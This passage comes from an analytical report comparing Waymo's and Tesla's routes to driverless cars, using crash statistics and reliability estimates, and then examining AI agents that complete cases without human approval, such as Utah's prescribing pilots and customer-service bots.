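Drivers may also have put off texting and eating until Pilot Assist was on, in which case some of the distraction would have happened anyway. That explains less well the increase over the month, which also appeared in an earlier trial with ten Pilot Assist drivers. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that those drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. They were also more than 12 times as likely to take both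 hands off the wheel as when driving manually.

Another study followed 14 people who were new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. They used Autopilot, an older Tesla assistance system, which then checked attention only through a torque sensor in the steering wheel. Over about 12,000 miles they set off 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles, and usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders became 26% more frequent per mile, while escalations to a more serious warning fell by 64%. Over the same period, IIHS found that drivers looked away from the road and took both hands off the wheel more often in the seconds around each reminder. They had learned how long they could ignore the wheel before the warnings escalated.

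These trials were far too small to measure crashes, but two crashes in early 2024 show what can happen when the driver fails to cover for the system. In both, Ford Mustang Mach-Es running BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free highway system, drove into stationary vehicles. One person died in San Antonio and, eight days later, two died in Philadelphia. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the drivers' overreliance on the automation contributed to both crashes (NTSB, 2026).

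In Philadelphia, neither the driver nor the system braked or steered before the impact. The NTSB found that moments earlier, the driver of a Hyundai ahead had swerved around the same stopped cars, then lost control and hit a barrier. Shepardson reported that Ford noted alcohol had impaired one of the two BlueCruise drivers. That driver might well have crashed in any car, but a company that relies on its customers to cover rare cases will be relying on some who are drunk.

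### What attention monitoring can fix

Monitoring changes how drivers behave. Alexandra Mueller, who led the Autopilot study, considered escalating reminders very effective at this, and the 64% fall in escalations supports her view. But drivers learned to nudge the wheel, which was enough to silence a reminder. The sensor also measured attention poorly, since about half of the warnings came while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel.

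A camera should do better, because it can check where the driver is looking. Tesla examined 513 million FSD lane changes in North America in late 2025 and found that in 0.6% of them, the car had told the driver to look at the road within the preceding seven seconds. Counting every kind of attention warning raises the figure to 2.5%. Tesla takes this as a sign of high attentiveness. The result is encouraging, but 0.6% is still about three million lane changes, and the figures leave out every lapse that the monitor missed or was set to tolerate.

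Tesla also tracked drivers' eyes before 28,307 lane changes in Europe. With FSD, drivers made at least one relevant check before about 92% of lane changes in either direction, compared with 91% of moves to the left and 81% of moves to the right in manual driving. The data came from Tesla's own test vehicles, although the company says demonstration drives with people who were not trained safety drivers gave consistent results. A bigger weakness is that a glance at the car's screen counted as a relevant check, so drivers could meet the standard without looking outside.

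IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* found that most systems had some safeguards against inattention, but not robust enough ones. The NTSB also listed the limits of driver monitoring among the safety problems in the Ford crashes.

Longer lapses of attention come with higher odds of a crash, so a reminder that cuts a lapse short should help. But IIHS warns that short lapses could become so frequent that the moments of attention between them do little good. None of these studies measured whether monitoring prevents crashes, so a safety benefit is plausible, but its size is unknown.

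### Crash rates for a car and its driver

Because drivers prevent some crashes, a crash rate for supervised miles measures the car and driver together. Tesla acknowledges this when it credits its results partly to drivers' ability to take over. The combined rate is the right one for deciding whether to allow supervised cars on the road, but not for deciding whether the cars can operate without a driver.

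The best independent crash data show no increase in crashes with partial automation, although the distraction studies might suggest one. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, combined police crash records from 17 US states with mileage estimates for 2017–2019 Nissan Rogues and 2013–2017 BMWs. She looked for a benefit from partial automation beyond that of simpler features such as automatic emergency braking.

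On freeways, Rogues with partial automation ran into the vehicle ahead 26% less often than Rogues with emergency braking alone. The gap was larger, at 43%, on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would seldom have used the automation, so the freeway difference may not be a benefit of the automation. The Rogues with partial automation also drifted out of their lanes less often, particularly in the dark, which suggests that better headlights may have helped. The BMWs showed no significant difference in lane departures. Emergency braking alone, by contrast, was associated with a 49% lower rate of rear-end crashes on freeways.

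Cicchino concluded that there was no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. Her data can't rule out a modest benefit or harm, because she had few crashes to work with and did not know how often drivers had used the systems. The systems were also early designs for highways, so her results provide little evidence about FSD on city streets.

Tesla has much more data on FSD, and some of it is relevant to the worry that drivers relax as software improves. On urban collectors, the roads that carry traffic through towns, FSD's rate of major collisions fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, while the rate for newer Teslas in manual driving hardly changed. Any loss of vigilance on those roads was evidently smaller than the gains from better software or other changes. On highways, the FSD rate rose by 17%, which could be due to chance.

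### How much safer than the average driver?

Lambert notes that Tesla's German page claims FSD is seven times safer than human drivers, using the estimated US average for comparison. Electrek reports that Tesla's US safety page lists one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD and one per 660,000 miles for the average US driver. According to Drive Tesla Canada, the FSD figure is based on 830 collisions over about 4.4 billion miles in the United States and Canada.

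Factors other than FSD account for much of this gap. Philip Koopman, a specialist in automated vehicle safety, points out in *New Tesla FSD safety data* (2025) that the average US car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety equipment that new cars have.

In the first ten months of 2025, Tesla counted one major collision per 850,000 miles among its cars without active safety features, mostly early models, and one per 2 million miles among newer cars with those features. People were driving manually in both groups, so FSD does not explain the newer cars' 57% lower collision rate.

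Road type also matters because drivers use FSD disproportionately on highways. Interstates carried 26% of US traffic in 2021 but had 10% of the crashes, according to Cicchino's figures. The table compares FSD with manual driving in Teslas that have active safety features, using Tesla's North American data for January to October 2025.

| Road type | Share of FSD miles | Share of manual miles | FSD: major collisions per million miles | Manual: major collisions per million miles |
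|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 63% | 46% | 0.118 | 0.213 |
| Arterial | 11% | 10% | 0.144 | 0.459 |
| Urban collector | 22% | 33% | 0.383 | 0.760 |
| Local access | 4% | 11% | 0.597 | 0.999 |
| All roads | 100% | 100% | 0.200 | 0.507 |

Over all roads, FSD's rate is 61% lower. To remove the effect of the road mix, one can apply FSD's rate on each type of road to the manual drivers' share of miles there:

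(0.457 × 0.118) + (0.100 × 0.144) + (0.330 × 0.383) + (0.113 × 0.597) ≈ 0.262.

That is 48% below the manual rate. Comparing similar cars on a similar mix of roads therefore shrinks the claimed factor of seven to about two. Koopman got a factor of 1.8 from the highway figures Tesla published in November 2025.

Tesla's crash totals and the US totals cover different events. Tesla counts a collision as major if an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys, while the US average also includes crashes in which the car was towed away but no airbag went off. Tesla counts a collision as "minor" only if the car's speed changes by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds. A car weighing 1,800 kg that hits an 80 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h loses only about 2 km/h from the impact itself, so some of the worst crashes on a city street could go uncounted. Koopman adds that a severe crash can destroy the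 equipment that reports it to Tesla.

Comparing Teslas only with other Teslas avoids the mismatch with the US average, but the result still depends on which crashes Tesla attributes to FSD. Tesla attributes a crash to FSD if the system was on at any point in the last five seconds. Federal reporting rules use 30 seconds. If a driver takes over from FSD six seconds before impact, Tesla counts the crash as manual. The 2025 data has 382 major collisions for FSD and 12,668 for manual driving, so moving 100 from manual to FSD would raise FSD's rate by 26% and lower the manual rate by less than 1%. Tesla has not shown how many such crashes there are.

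The counts deserve some trust because Tesla spent several months auditing them with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority. But Tesla did not adjust for weather, traffic or time of day, and it describes the results as associations rather than estimates of cause. FSD is probably used in easier conditions than manual driving, since drivers can keep control when conditions are difficult and, according to some reports Koopman cites, sun glare can make the system switch off. This bias might be partly offset if people turn FSD on when they are tired or drunk, as anecdotes suggest some do.

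Tesla could remove much of this uncertainty with an experiment. It already offers free trials of FSD, and it could assign them to owners at random. It could then compare the crash rates of owners who got a trial and owners who didn't, counting all their driving, whether the system was on or off. This would show whether access to FSD reduces crashes, regardless of which miles drivers considered easy enough to hand over.

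## Whether either strategy leads to broad full autonomy

Waymo and Tesla both want to build a car that drives itself almost anywhere without supervision. Waymo already runs cars without drivers and is expanding where they operate, while Tesla is trying to remove the driver who supervises a system that already works in a wide range of places. Each company is betting that its remaining step is easier than the other's.

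### Adding one area at a time

The argument for starting narrow assumes that driving in one city is mostly like driving in another. If so, software that works in Phoenix needs only modest changes for Dallas, and the engineering cost of each new city falls. The argument also requires that the other costs of opening a city stay below what the service can earn there, and that the driving conditions left for last not be so hard that expansion stalls before the cars can go nearly everywhere.

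Waymo's pace suggests that its software does carry over between cities. The company took more than four years to go from one city to three. In February 2026 it opened Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando on a single day, bringing its total to 10, according to *Waymo's Expansion Is Leaving Tesla In The Dust* (Levin, 2026). By the end of October it had 15. But Waymo may also have been spending more, and the number of cities does not show what each one cost.

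Better software does little to reduce some of those costs. *Tesla's robotaxi strategy looks a lot like Waymo's* (Understanding AI, 2025) lists depots, local support staff, permits and relationships with first responders, and estimates that launching in a new city can take a year or more. In San Diego, about 20 months passed between the first supervised tests and full public service.

The cost of detailed maps is more disputed. Elon Musk has long argued that Waymo could not afford to make and maintain them for the whole country. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, told Understanding AI that mapping was not a significant factor in the company's expansion. Understanding AI found Dolgov more convincing, because taxis already in service can collect fresh sensor data as they drive. That works less well in a rural county where few taxis would go than in a busy city.

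Recent failures on freeways are the best reason to doubt that the remaining conditions will be manageable. On November 5, 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into a freeway construction zone in California. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways until the company shows that it has fixed the problem (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction zone encounters involved no injuries or collisions.

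Waymo suspended freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including in states where no ban applied. The affected areas were the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). Most of Waymo's cities had never had freeway rides.

The department told Kelety that similar incidents had occurred on May 18. If Waymo tried to fix the problem during its earlier freeway pause, which ended in July, the fix did not prevent the problem from recurring.

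This setback involves a type of situation that exists in every city. Waymo could therefore keep adding cities and still be unable to use interstates, which makes the number of cities a poor measure of progress towards driving everywhere. But a fix that worked in California would probably work in the other states too.

### Keeping the scope and removing the driver

The argument for starting broad has four premises:

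1. Supervised cars meet nearly every kind of road and odd event, so they supply the examples that the software needs.
2. Training on those examples keeps making the software more reliable, until it no longer needs a driver.
3. The company can tell from supervised driving when the software has reached that point.
4. Removing the driver then takes little more than a software update, because customers already own the cars and the software does not depend on local preparation.

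If all four hold, people in small towns could have a driverless car long before any taxi operator found it worthwhile to serve them.

In a post on the lessons of its driverless miles, Waymo (2026) called the idea of improving driver assistance into full autonomy a "false summit", as Lambert (2026) reported in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving*. Waymo argues that neither simulation nor supervised driving can replicate what a system learns when no human is there to back it up. It also argues that cameras alone are not enough for safe full autonomy. Tesla's cars rely on cameras alone, so if Waymo is right, no amount of data from them would be sufficient.

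Waymo has an interest in this argument. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) points out that the safety standards Waymo wants regulators to adopt would favour a company with a long head start. Waymo also drives supervised miles in every new city before removing the human specialist, so it evidently finds them useful.

Still, a company can't learn everything it needs to know from supervised driving. Drivers often step in before the company can see what would have happened after an error, and they deal with breakdowns themselves. Even billions of miles of data from owners' cars can include almost nothing about what an empty car should do when it gets stuck.

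Tesla has run into one such problem. On its July 2026 earnings call, Tesla (2026) said it is building satellite links into the Cybercab, its purpose-built taxi, because mobile coverage is poor even in parts of Silicon Valley. Musk did not want taxis stranded by a lost signal, which would not stop a human driver.

A company can fill these gaps by running some cars without drivers in a small area while its customers keep supervising theirs everywhere else, as Tesla has chosen to do.

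### Tesla's driverless zones

Tesla is a useful test because it now sells both kinds of product. Its driverless taxis run a newer version of FSD, its supervised system, but operate only in small zones.

Tesla's taxi service began in Austin in June 2025 with a safety monitor in each passenger seat. Tesla removed the first monitors around the end of that year. By July 2026, its taxis had driven 380,000 miles with no monitor, across six cities in two states, which Reuters' *Tesla's once-bullish tone on robotaxis shifts* (2026) names as Texas and Florida.

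Most of the zones cover a small part of their city. In Miami, the original zone covered mostly West Miami and a strip towards two neighbouring towns. *Tesla pushes unsupervised FSD to Q2 2027, and only inside Robotaxi zones* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the taxis stick to low-speed routes, largely stay off highways and avoid the harder parts of town. In the San Francisco Bay Area, Tesla's taxis still have a safety driver. Lambert attributes this to Tesla's reluctance to give California's regulator the data it requires from more automated vehicles.

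Even the published map can overstate where the cars go. In October 2026, Tesla extended its Houston zone along a corridor to downtown. Ethan McKanna, a former Tesla employee who runs a website that tracks the fleet, tried to order a car there. The app rejected some pickup points inside the boundary and quoted him about 40 minutes for a two-block trip, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla’s rocket-shaped Robotaxi map in Houston is partly ‘fake’*. McKanna said that other operators also leave out streets inside their advertised zones, but that Houston was the worst case he had seen.

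An analyst on the July call asked why Tesla was spreading a few dozen cars across several cities rather than adding more in one. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads Tesla's AI work, said he wanted to prove that the software works in many places without much effort in each. The finance chief, Vaibhav Taneja, said he wanted to fix operational problems while the fleet was small. Lars Moravy, another executive, cited rules that vary between cities and states.

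Local rules can explain why Tesla opens one city at a time, but not why its taxis avoid highways and difficult districts in cities where it already has permission to operate. Reliability is a better explanation for that, and Musk said on the same call that it was the only thing really limiting growth.

By early 2025, Understanding AI had noted that Tesla's plans were starting to resemble Waymo's. Tesla was preparing a geofenced service in one city and had advertised for remote operators. Musk replied that the software was general and would work beyond Austin, and that Tesla was starting small out of caution. Tesla also has to repeat some work for each new vehicle model, as Waymo does. Musk said in July that Tesla needed driving data from the Cybercab itself before it could put many on the road, despite having millions of other Teslas to learn from.

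Tesla's case for its taxis is now close to Waymo's case for its own, though the two companies still disagree about sensors, maps and how to train the software. Elluswamy expects the time needed to launch in each new city to "trend towards zero", until Tesla can open whole states at once. Tesla launched in six cities within months of removing the first monitors, which gives his prediction some support, though a small zone of easy streets should be quick to open.

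Tesla's service is also growing fast. Dow (2026) reports in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles* that it passed one million driverless miles in early September, and 苏 puts the total at nearly two million by the end of that month. For one week in October, Tesla's taxis covered more miles in Austin than Waymo's, but nationally Waymo was still driving about seven times as far each week, as Lambert (2026) reported in *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*.

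### The wait for owners' cars

The main test of the broad strategy is whether Tesla can remove the driver from cars that customers already own. Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas* (2026) reports that in April 2026 Musk guessed this would begin in the fourth quarter. He expected to release it gradually, as Tesla confirmed that each area was safe, and mentioned complex intersections, bad road markings and weather as obstacles.

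In October, Elluswamy moved the target to the second quarter of 2027 and described a more limited first step. Owners would add their cars to Tesla's managed taxi fleet, so the cars would drive without supervision only where the taxis already operate. *Tesla repousse la conduite autonome non supervisée à 2027* (Loupia, 2026) reports the same date and limit.

Musk's earlier forecasts give little reason to rely on the new date. According to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Robotaxis Are Nowhere Near Musk’s Outlandish Vision* (2026), he said in July 2025 that Tesla would probably offer driverless rides to about half the US population by the end of that year. He also predicted 500 taxis in Austin by then. In February 2026, Levin found 44 listed as active there.

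Tesla's reasons for the delay matter more than the missed dates. In January, Musk had set a threshold of 10 billion miles of data. By April, Tesla was close to that total, and its drivers were adding miles quickly enough to pass it soon. But by then Musk instead attributed the delay to major changes that Tesla was planning to the software's design. He thought it made no sense to remove drivers on a large scale before those changes arrived.

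Electrek objects that software always has improvements on the way, so this standard would postpone the release forever. That is a little harsh, since a company can reasonably wait a few months for one large improvement. The objection would be stronger if Tesla gave the same reason again once the new version was in use. Either way, the delay counts against the idea that enough miles of driving data will produce full autonomy on their own. A better design might learn more from the same data, but in that case the problem was at least partly the design.

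The cars' hardware is another obstacle. Musk said in April that Teslas with the Hardware 3 computer, which the company fitted to cars sold between 2019 and 2023, cannot drive unsupervised. That computer has an eighth of the memory bandwidth of its successor. Upgrading one of these cars means replacing the computer and every camera, and Musk expected Tesla to need small factories in major cities to do the work.

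Loupia reports that Tesla also plans to sell the first Cybercabs to customers before the end of 2026. The Cybercab has no steering wheel, so its owner could not take over on roads outside Tesla's zones. Unless the zones grow, a private buyer would presumably get a car usable in far fewer places than an ordinary Tesla.

### How many driverless miles are enough

Only Tesla's driverless miles can show whether its cars are safe without a driver, and there are still too few of those miles to conclude much about serious injuries.

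The human benchmark that Waymo uses works out at about 0.21 crashes with a serious injury or death per million miles. At that rate, people driving Tesla's two million driverless miles would have had about 0.4 such crashes. If crashes happen independently at a steady rate, the chance of having none when the expected number is *m* is e^(−*m*). Here that is

e^(−0.43) ≈ 0.65.

A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would therefore have about a 65% chance of a clean record over this distance.

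The same formula gives the distance that Tesla would need. After *n* million miles with no serious crash, the 95% upper bound on the crash rate is the rate at which such a record would have had only a 5% chance:

upper bound = ln(20) / *n* ≈ 3 / *n* crashes per million miles.

For two million clean miles, the bound is 1.5 serious crashes per million miles, about seven times the human benchmark. Tesla would need about 14 million clean miles to bring the bound below the benchmark, or about 22 million miles with one serious crash. To rule out a rate worse than Waymo's, about 0.011 per million, Tesla would need about 270 million clean miles.

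Tesla's taxis probably drive on easier roads than those in Waymo's benchmark, since they favour low-speed routes, and these figures don't account for that. If human drivers crashed half as often on those easier roads, Tesla would need 28 million clean miles rather than 14 million. The figures also don't account for Tesla's ongoing software updates.

In July, Elluswamy told investors that 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" should be a huge validation of Tesla's approach. Human drivers would have had about 0.08 serious-injury crashes in that distance, so the record was almost no evidence about how often Tesla's cars have them. Crashes that deploy an airbag are more common, so they would be more informative. Waymo's benchmark implies that human drivers would have about 3.2 of them in two million miles, with only about a 4% chance of having none.

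A complete count of airbag crashes in Tesla's driverless taxis would therefore already be useful. Elluswamy's statement about "notable incidents" can't replace it, because he did not define the term and he excluded cases in which someone else hit a stationary taxi. Waymo's figures include those cases.

Tesla may soon reach 14 million miles. Waymo was driving about four million miles a week in February. At a seventh of that rate, or about 570,000 miles a week, Tesla would add the missing 12 million miles in about five months, even without further growth. It could reach the total by around the time it hopes to admit owners' cars.

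But those miles would mostly be evidence about the zones where Tesla drove them. If Tesla had to collect another 14 million in each new kind of area, it would lose much of the speed it expects from general software. Waymo has the same difficulty, since it couldn't tell from its good record on city streets how its cars would behave around freeway construction. How fast either company can expand depends on how much evidence from one set of conditions it can safely apply to the next.

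The distance needed to confirm reliability also rises with the reliability required. Musk describes Tesla's progress as a "march of nines", meaning 99.9% reliability, then 99.99% and so on. Each extra nine makes failures ten times rarer, so the company needs ten times as many miles without a failure to confirm it. Musk named 99.999999% as an ideal. If he meant the share of miles without a failure, that is one failure in 100 million miles, and confirming it would take about 300 million miles without one.

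### When removing the human pays

A company could solve the driving and still find that in many places it costs more to remove the human than to keep one. Suppose that opening an area to driverless service costs *F*, a human supervisor costs *h* per trip, and remote support for a driverless car costs *r* per trip. Removing the supervisor saves *h* − *r* on each trip, so it pays for itself after

*F* / (*h* − *r*) trips.

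As an invented example, suppose *F* is $20 million, *h* is $12 and *r* is $2. The company breaks even after two million trips. A city with 20,000 trips a week reaches that number in 100 weeks, but a town with 500 trips a week needs about 77 years. For the town to break even in 100 weeks, the opening cost would have to fall to $500,000.

Adding areas one by one therefore leads to broad autonomy only if *F* falls a lot. Cheaper engineering would help, as would sharing a depot between several towns or persuading a state to issue one permit for all of them. Elluswamy is in effect predicting a very small *F* when he says that launch times will approach zero.

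Andrej Karpathy, who used to lead AI work at Tesla, doubts that driverless taxis are economical yet. *Self-driving cars aren't nearly a solved problem* quotes an interview in which he pointed to the capital cost of the fleets and to the remote staff who support them. The remote staff now look like the smaller problem. At an assumed $40 an hour, Waymo's 70 remote agents would cost about $1.20 for each of the 400,000 weekly rides it was giving in February. Karpathy's objection has more force for the cars and their sensors, which that figure leaves out along with roadside crews and cleaning.

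The calculation is different for a privately owned car because the owner supervises it for free. *h* is therefore zero for Tesla, and removing the driver saves the company nothing while adding the cost of remote support and probably more of the liability for crashes. Tesla gains only if owners will pay extra for a car that lets them read or sleep. If they would pay $3 a trip for that and the other invented numbers stayed the same, Tesla would clear $1 a trip and need 20 million trips to recover the cost of opening an area. Tesla has to pay the supervisor in a taxi, which may be one reason it is removing drivers from taxis first.

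## AI agents that do one job without approval

A taxi company that removes the driver saves a wage on every trip. Clinics and call centres can save on wages in the same way whenever an AI agent finishes a case without anyone approving it. Like the taxi company, they have to limit the system to cases it handles reliably, but most of those limits can't be defined geographically.

### What takes the place of the ODD

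An agent's equivalent of an ODD has four main parts: a fixed list of tasks, a limited set of data and tools, a limited set of outputs, and a rule for handing a case to a person. Since October 2026, the New York start-up Nolla Health has run an acne-prescribing agent in Utah with all four parts. The table draws on the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| Part of the boundary | Driverless taxi | Nolla's acne agent |
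|---|---|---|
| Task | Carry passengers between permitted stops | Assess and treat mild to moderate acne in adults |
| Data and tools | Sensors, maps, vehicle controls | Questionnaire, photographs of the face, a link to a pharmacy |
| Outputs | Driving within set speeds and roads | Approved creams and gels, such as tretinoin, clindamycin and azelaic acid |
| Handover | Stop safely and call for help | Block or refer anyone who is under 18, pregnant, breastfeeding or severely affected, or who has a reason not to take the drugs |

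Some of these limits are as easy to enforce as a geofence. Ordinary code can check each drug the AI model proposes against the approved list and block any that isn't on it.

The limit on severity is harder to enforce. Utah excludes patients who score above 3.5 on the Investigator Global Assessment, a scale that runs from 0 for clear skin to 4 for severe acne. Nolla's app calculates a severity score from the patient's photographs, according to *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (Sunil, 2026). A self-driving taxi can misread a junction and still locate itself correctly, but if the app scores a severe case too low, it will probably choose the wrong treatment, and it will also fail to detect that the patient is outside its scope.

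The agent's limits also depend on some facts it can't observe. A patient may not know she is pregnant, or may not mention another medicine she takes.

Another problem is that tasks described as "routine" or as a "renewal" can require judgement. Doctronic, another New York start-up, has an agent in Utah that renews prescriptions a doctor has already written. Its list held 190 common drugs and left out painkillers, injectables and drugs for ADHD, according to Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026). Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, argues in its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) that a renewal often requires someone to judge whether the patient's condition has changed, whether blood tests are overdue and whether a newer medicine interacts with the old one. The state has since taken two drugs off Doctronic's list: butalbital, a sedative used in headache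 pills, and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms.

A company can limit an agent's outputs much more reliably than it can limit the agent's task. Software can block a customer-service agent from issuing any refund above $50, but a written instruction to refund only "reasonable" claims leaves the model to decide which claims qualify.

### The acne pilot in Utah

Adults in Utah can subscribe to Nolla's app from $4.99 a month, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). Patients prove their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. About 10 to 15 minutes later, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that patients then check in weekly, and those who aren't improving go to one of Nolla's clinicians.

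Physicians step back in three stages, which ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) takes from the company's announcement:

1. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently review every prescription before it goes out. This lasts at least four weeks.
2. For up to 500 patients, the app prescribes directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly. This lasts at least eight weeks.
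3. From then on, a physician reviews a 10% sample each month, along with every case that involves an escalation or a side effect.

The state's description also has two physicians in the first stage and monthly samples in the third. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes one physician at the start and weekly samples at the end. The pilot opened on October 5, 2026, so it can't reach the third stage before December 28.

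To move up a stage, Nolla needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends the same approach for agents in general, with developers relaxing approval requirements as an agent proves reliable.

The agreement target is a reasonable filter. Nolla says clinicians already agree with more than 96% of the system's recommendations. If the true rate is 96% and each of the first 100 patients counts as one case, the system has about a 79% chance of reaching 95 agreements. A system with a true rate of 90% would have about a 6% chance. However, physicians who see the AI's answer before giving their own may accept it too readily, which would raise the score of a good or bad system.

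Meeting the target of no serious adverse events would provide much less evidence of safety. By the formula used earlier for driverless miles, 100 patients without such an event are consistent with a true rate as high as 3%, and 500 patients with a rate as high as 0.6%. In the first stage, physicians can also stop a dangerous prescription before it reaches a patient, so a clean record at that stage, like one from supervised miles, would not show how safe the system is without human oversight. Acne creams seldom cause serious harm, which is probably a better reason for confidence than any result from the first few hundred patients.

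Utah sets a higher bar for Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. Its agent must reach more than 98% agreement on 250 cases reviewed in advance, then more than 99% on 1,000 reviewed afterwards, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Physicians may differ more over a first treatment than over whether to continue one, but a wrong psychiatric renewal can also do more damage.

Doctronic's pilot shows how a staged plan can end advance approval on too little evidence. Its original agreement let the company stop seeking approval once it had filled 250 prescriptions in total. That averages just over one prescription for each of the 190 drugs covered, and a few common drugs could have accounted for nearly all of them, leaving little evidence about the others. The state now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medications. Similarly, Waymo's good record on city streets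 was weak evidence of how its cars would handle freeway construction zones.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter of concern about Doctronic. *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the board wanted the pilot halted. The state replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). However, *Healthcare AI* (State of Utah), a set of slides for the board, reports early figures showing that clinicians agreed with Doctronic's system as often as with each other and that the system generally erred towards caution.

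If a serious adverse event occurs in Nolla's pilot, the company must report it within 24 hours and return to full physician review. This lets Nolla restore supervision without narrowing its scope. Waymo had no such option on freeways, so it had to stop driving on them.

Utah can waive only its own rules, so the state's approval leaves a federal question open. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked in ASCO AI in Oncology whether Nolla's app is a medical device and, if so, whether it needed permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before the pilot began.

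### Eye screening since 2018

In April 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, a medical AI, to work without a clinician. It screens people with diabetes for retinopathy, damage to the retina that can lead to blindness. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either seeing an eye specialist or being screened again in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

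*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices* (Michael Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial behind that decision. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten primary care sites, and compared the software's results with those of expert graders who had more detailed images. The software detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. It could give a result for 96.1% of patients.

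Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 people screened have the disease. The software would refer 87 of them and miss 13. It would also refer about 84 healthy people, so nearly half of its referrals would be false alarms, but each leads only to an unnecessary specialist appointment. The missed cases are more serious, though the disease usually develops slowly enough for the next annual screening to offer another chance to catch it, whereas a driverless car can rarely correct a mistake later.

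The main benefit is that patients don't need a separate appointment. In a trial that Risa Wolf and colleagues published in 2024, 164 people aged 8 to 21 with diabetes either had the AI screening during a normal clinic visit or were referred to an eye doctor. All of the first group completed an eye exam within six months, compared with 22% of the second.

Even so, clinics adopted AI retinopathy screening slowly. *Characterizing the Clinical Adoption of Medical AI Devices through U.S. Insurance Claims* (Wu et al., 2023) found about 15,000 claims for it in a large claims database running to mid-2023. The database doesn't include every patient, but that is still few compared with the roughly 38 million Americans who have diabetes. Part of the reason may be fixed costs, which also keep taxis out of small towns. A clinic has to buy a camera, train staff and change its routine for one test.

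IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, has rivals today, and these products still do essentially the job that the FDA first authorised.

### Customer service and payment per case

Companies have found customer-service agents much easier to adopt, since these need no camera and can start with the text of a firm's help pages. A typical agent answers questions, looks up orders and may issue small refunds. It hands the conversation to a person when the customer asks for one, when it can't find an answer, or when the customer raises a topic the firm has reserved for staff.

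Intercom, a customer-service software company, charges $0.99 for each case that its agent, Fin, resolves. In late 2025 it reported that Fin's average resolution rate was about two-thirds. Zendesk and Sierra also charge for their agents per resolved case. Under these contracts the seller bears some of the cost of failure, because it earns nothing from a case that goes to a human.

Deciding what counts as resolved is difficult. Intercom counts a case as resolved if the customer confirms that the answer helped or leaves without asking for more help. Some of the customers who leave without confirming have presumably given up. If one in ten of Fin's resolved cases ended that way, a reported resolution rate of 67% would mean a real rate of about 60%.

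Payment per resolution also gives the seller a reason to make it hard for customers to reach a human. Utah tries to remove that incentive from its medical pilots with agreements under which a company gains nothing by escalating fewer cases. A firm that buys a customer-service agent could similarly withhold payment if the customer returns with the same problem within a week.

Klarna, a Swedish payments company, is the best-known case of a firm that relied too heavily on an AI agent. In February 2024 it announced that its AI assistant had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer-service chats, and was doing the work of 700 full-time human agents. Klarna also reported 25% fewer repeat enquiries, which suggests that most of the assistant's answers solved the customer's problem. But in May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg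 that the company had put too much weight on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began hiring people again so that customers could always speak to a person.

Klarna mainly changed the rule for when its assistant hands a customer over to a person, having learned that some customers want a person even when the software could have solved their problem. The company kept using the assistant, though commentators often treat the change as a retreat from automation. By late 2025, Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of about 850 human agents.

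### How far deployed agents go alone

Nolla, IDx-DR and Fin are unusual because they finish cases on their own. Most agents that companies had deployed by late 2025 worked within narrow limits and still had people checking them.

The best evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025), which draws on interviews with 20 teams that had deployed agents and a survey of 306 people who build them, both conducted between April and November 2025. Of those surveyed, 86 had a system in production or a pilot. Among the 60 who reported how many steps their agent took before a person intervened, 68% said fewer than 10 and 47% said fewer than five.

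Sixteen of the 20 teams set the sequence of tasks in advance. One insurance-approval agent, for example, always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in a sandbox with strict automatic checks on the results. Some teams gave the agent read-only access, so it could write a bug report but not change the running system. Others gave it the same permissions as the employee using it.

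Some teams had a second model score each answer, sent the low-scoring ones to experts, and checked a random sample of the rest. Nolla plans to eventually use a similar system.

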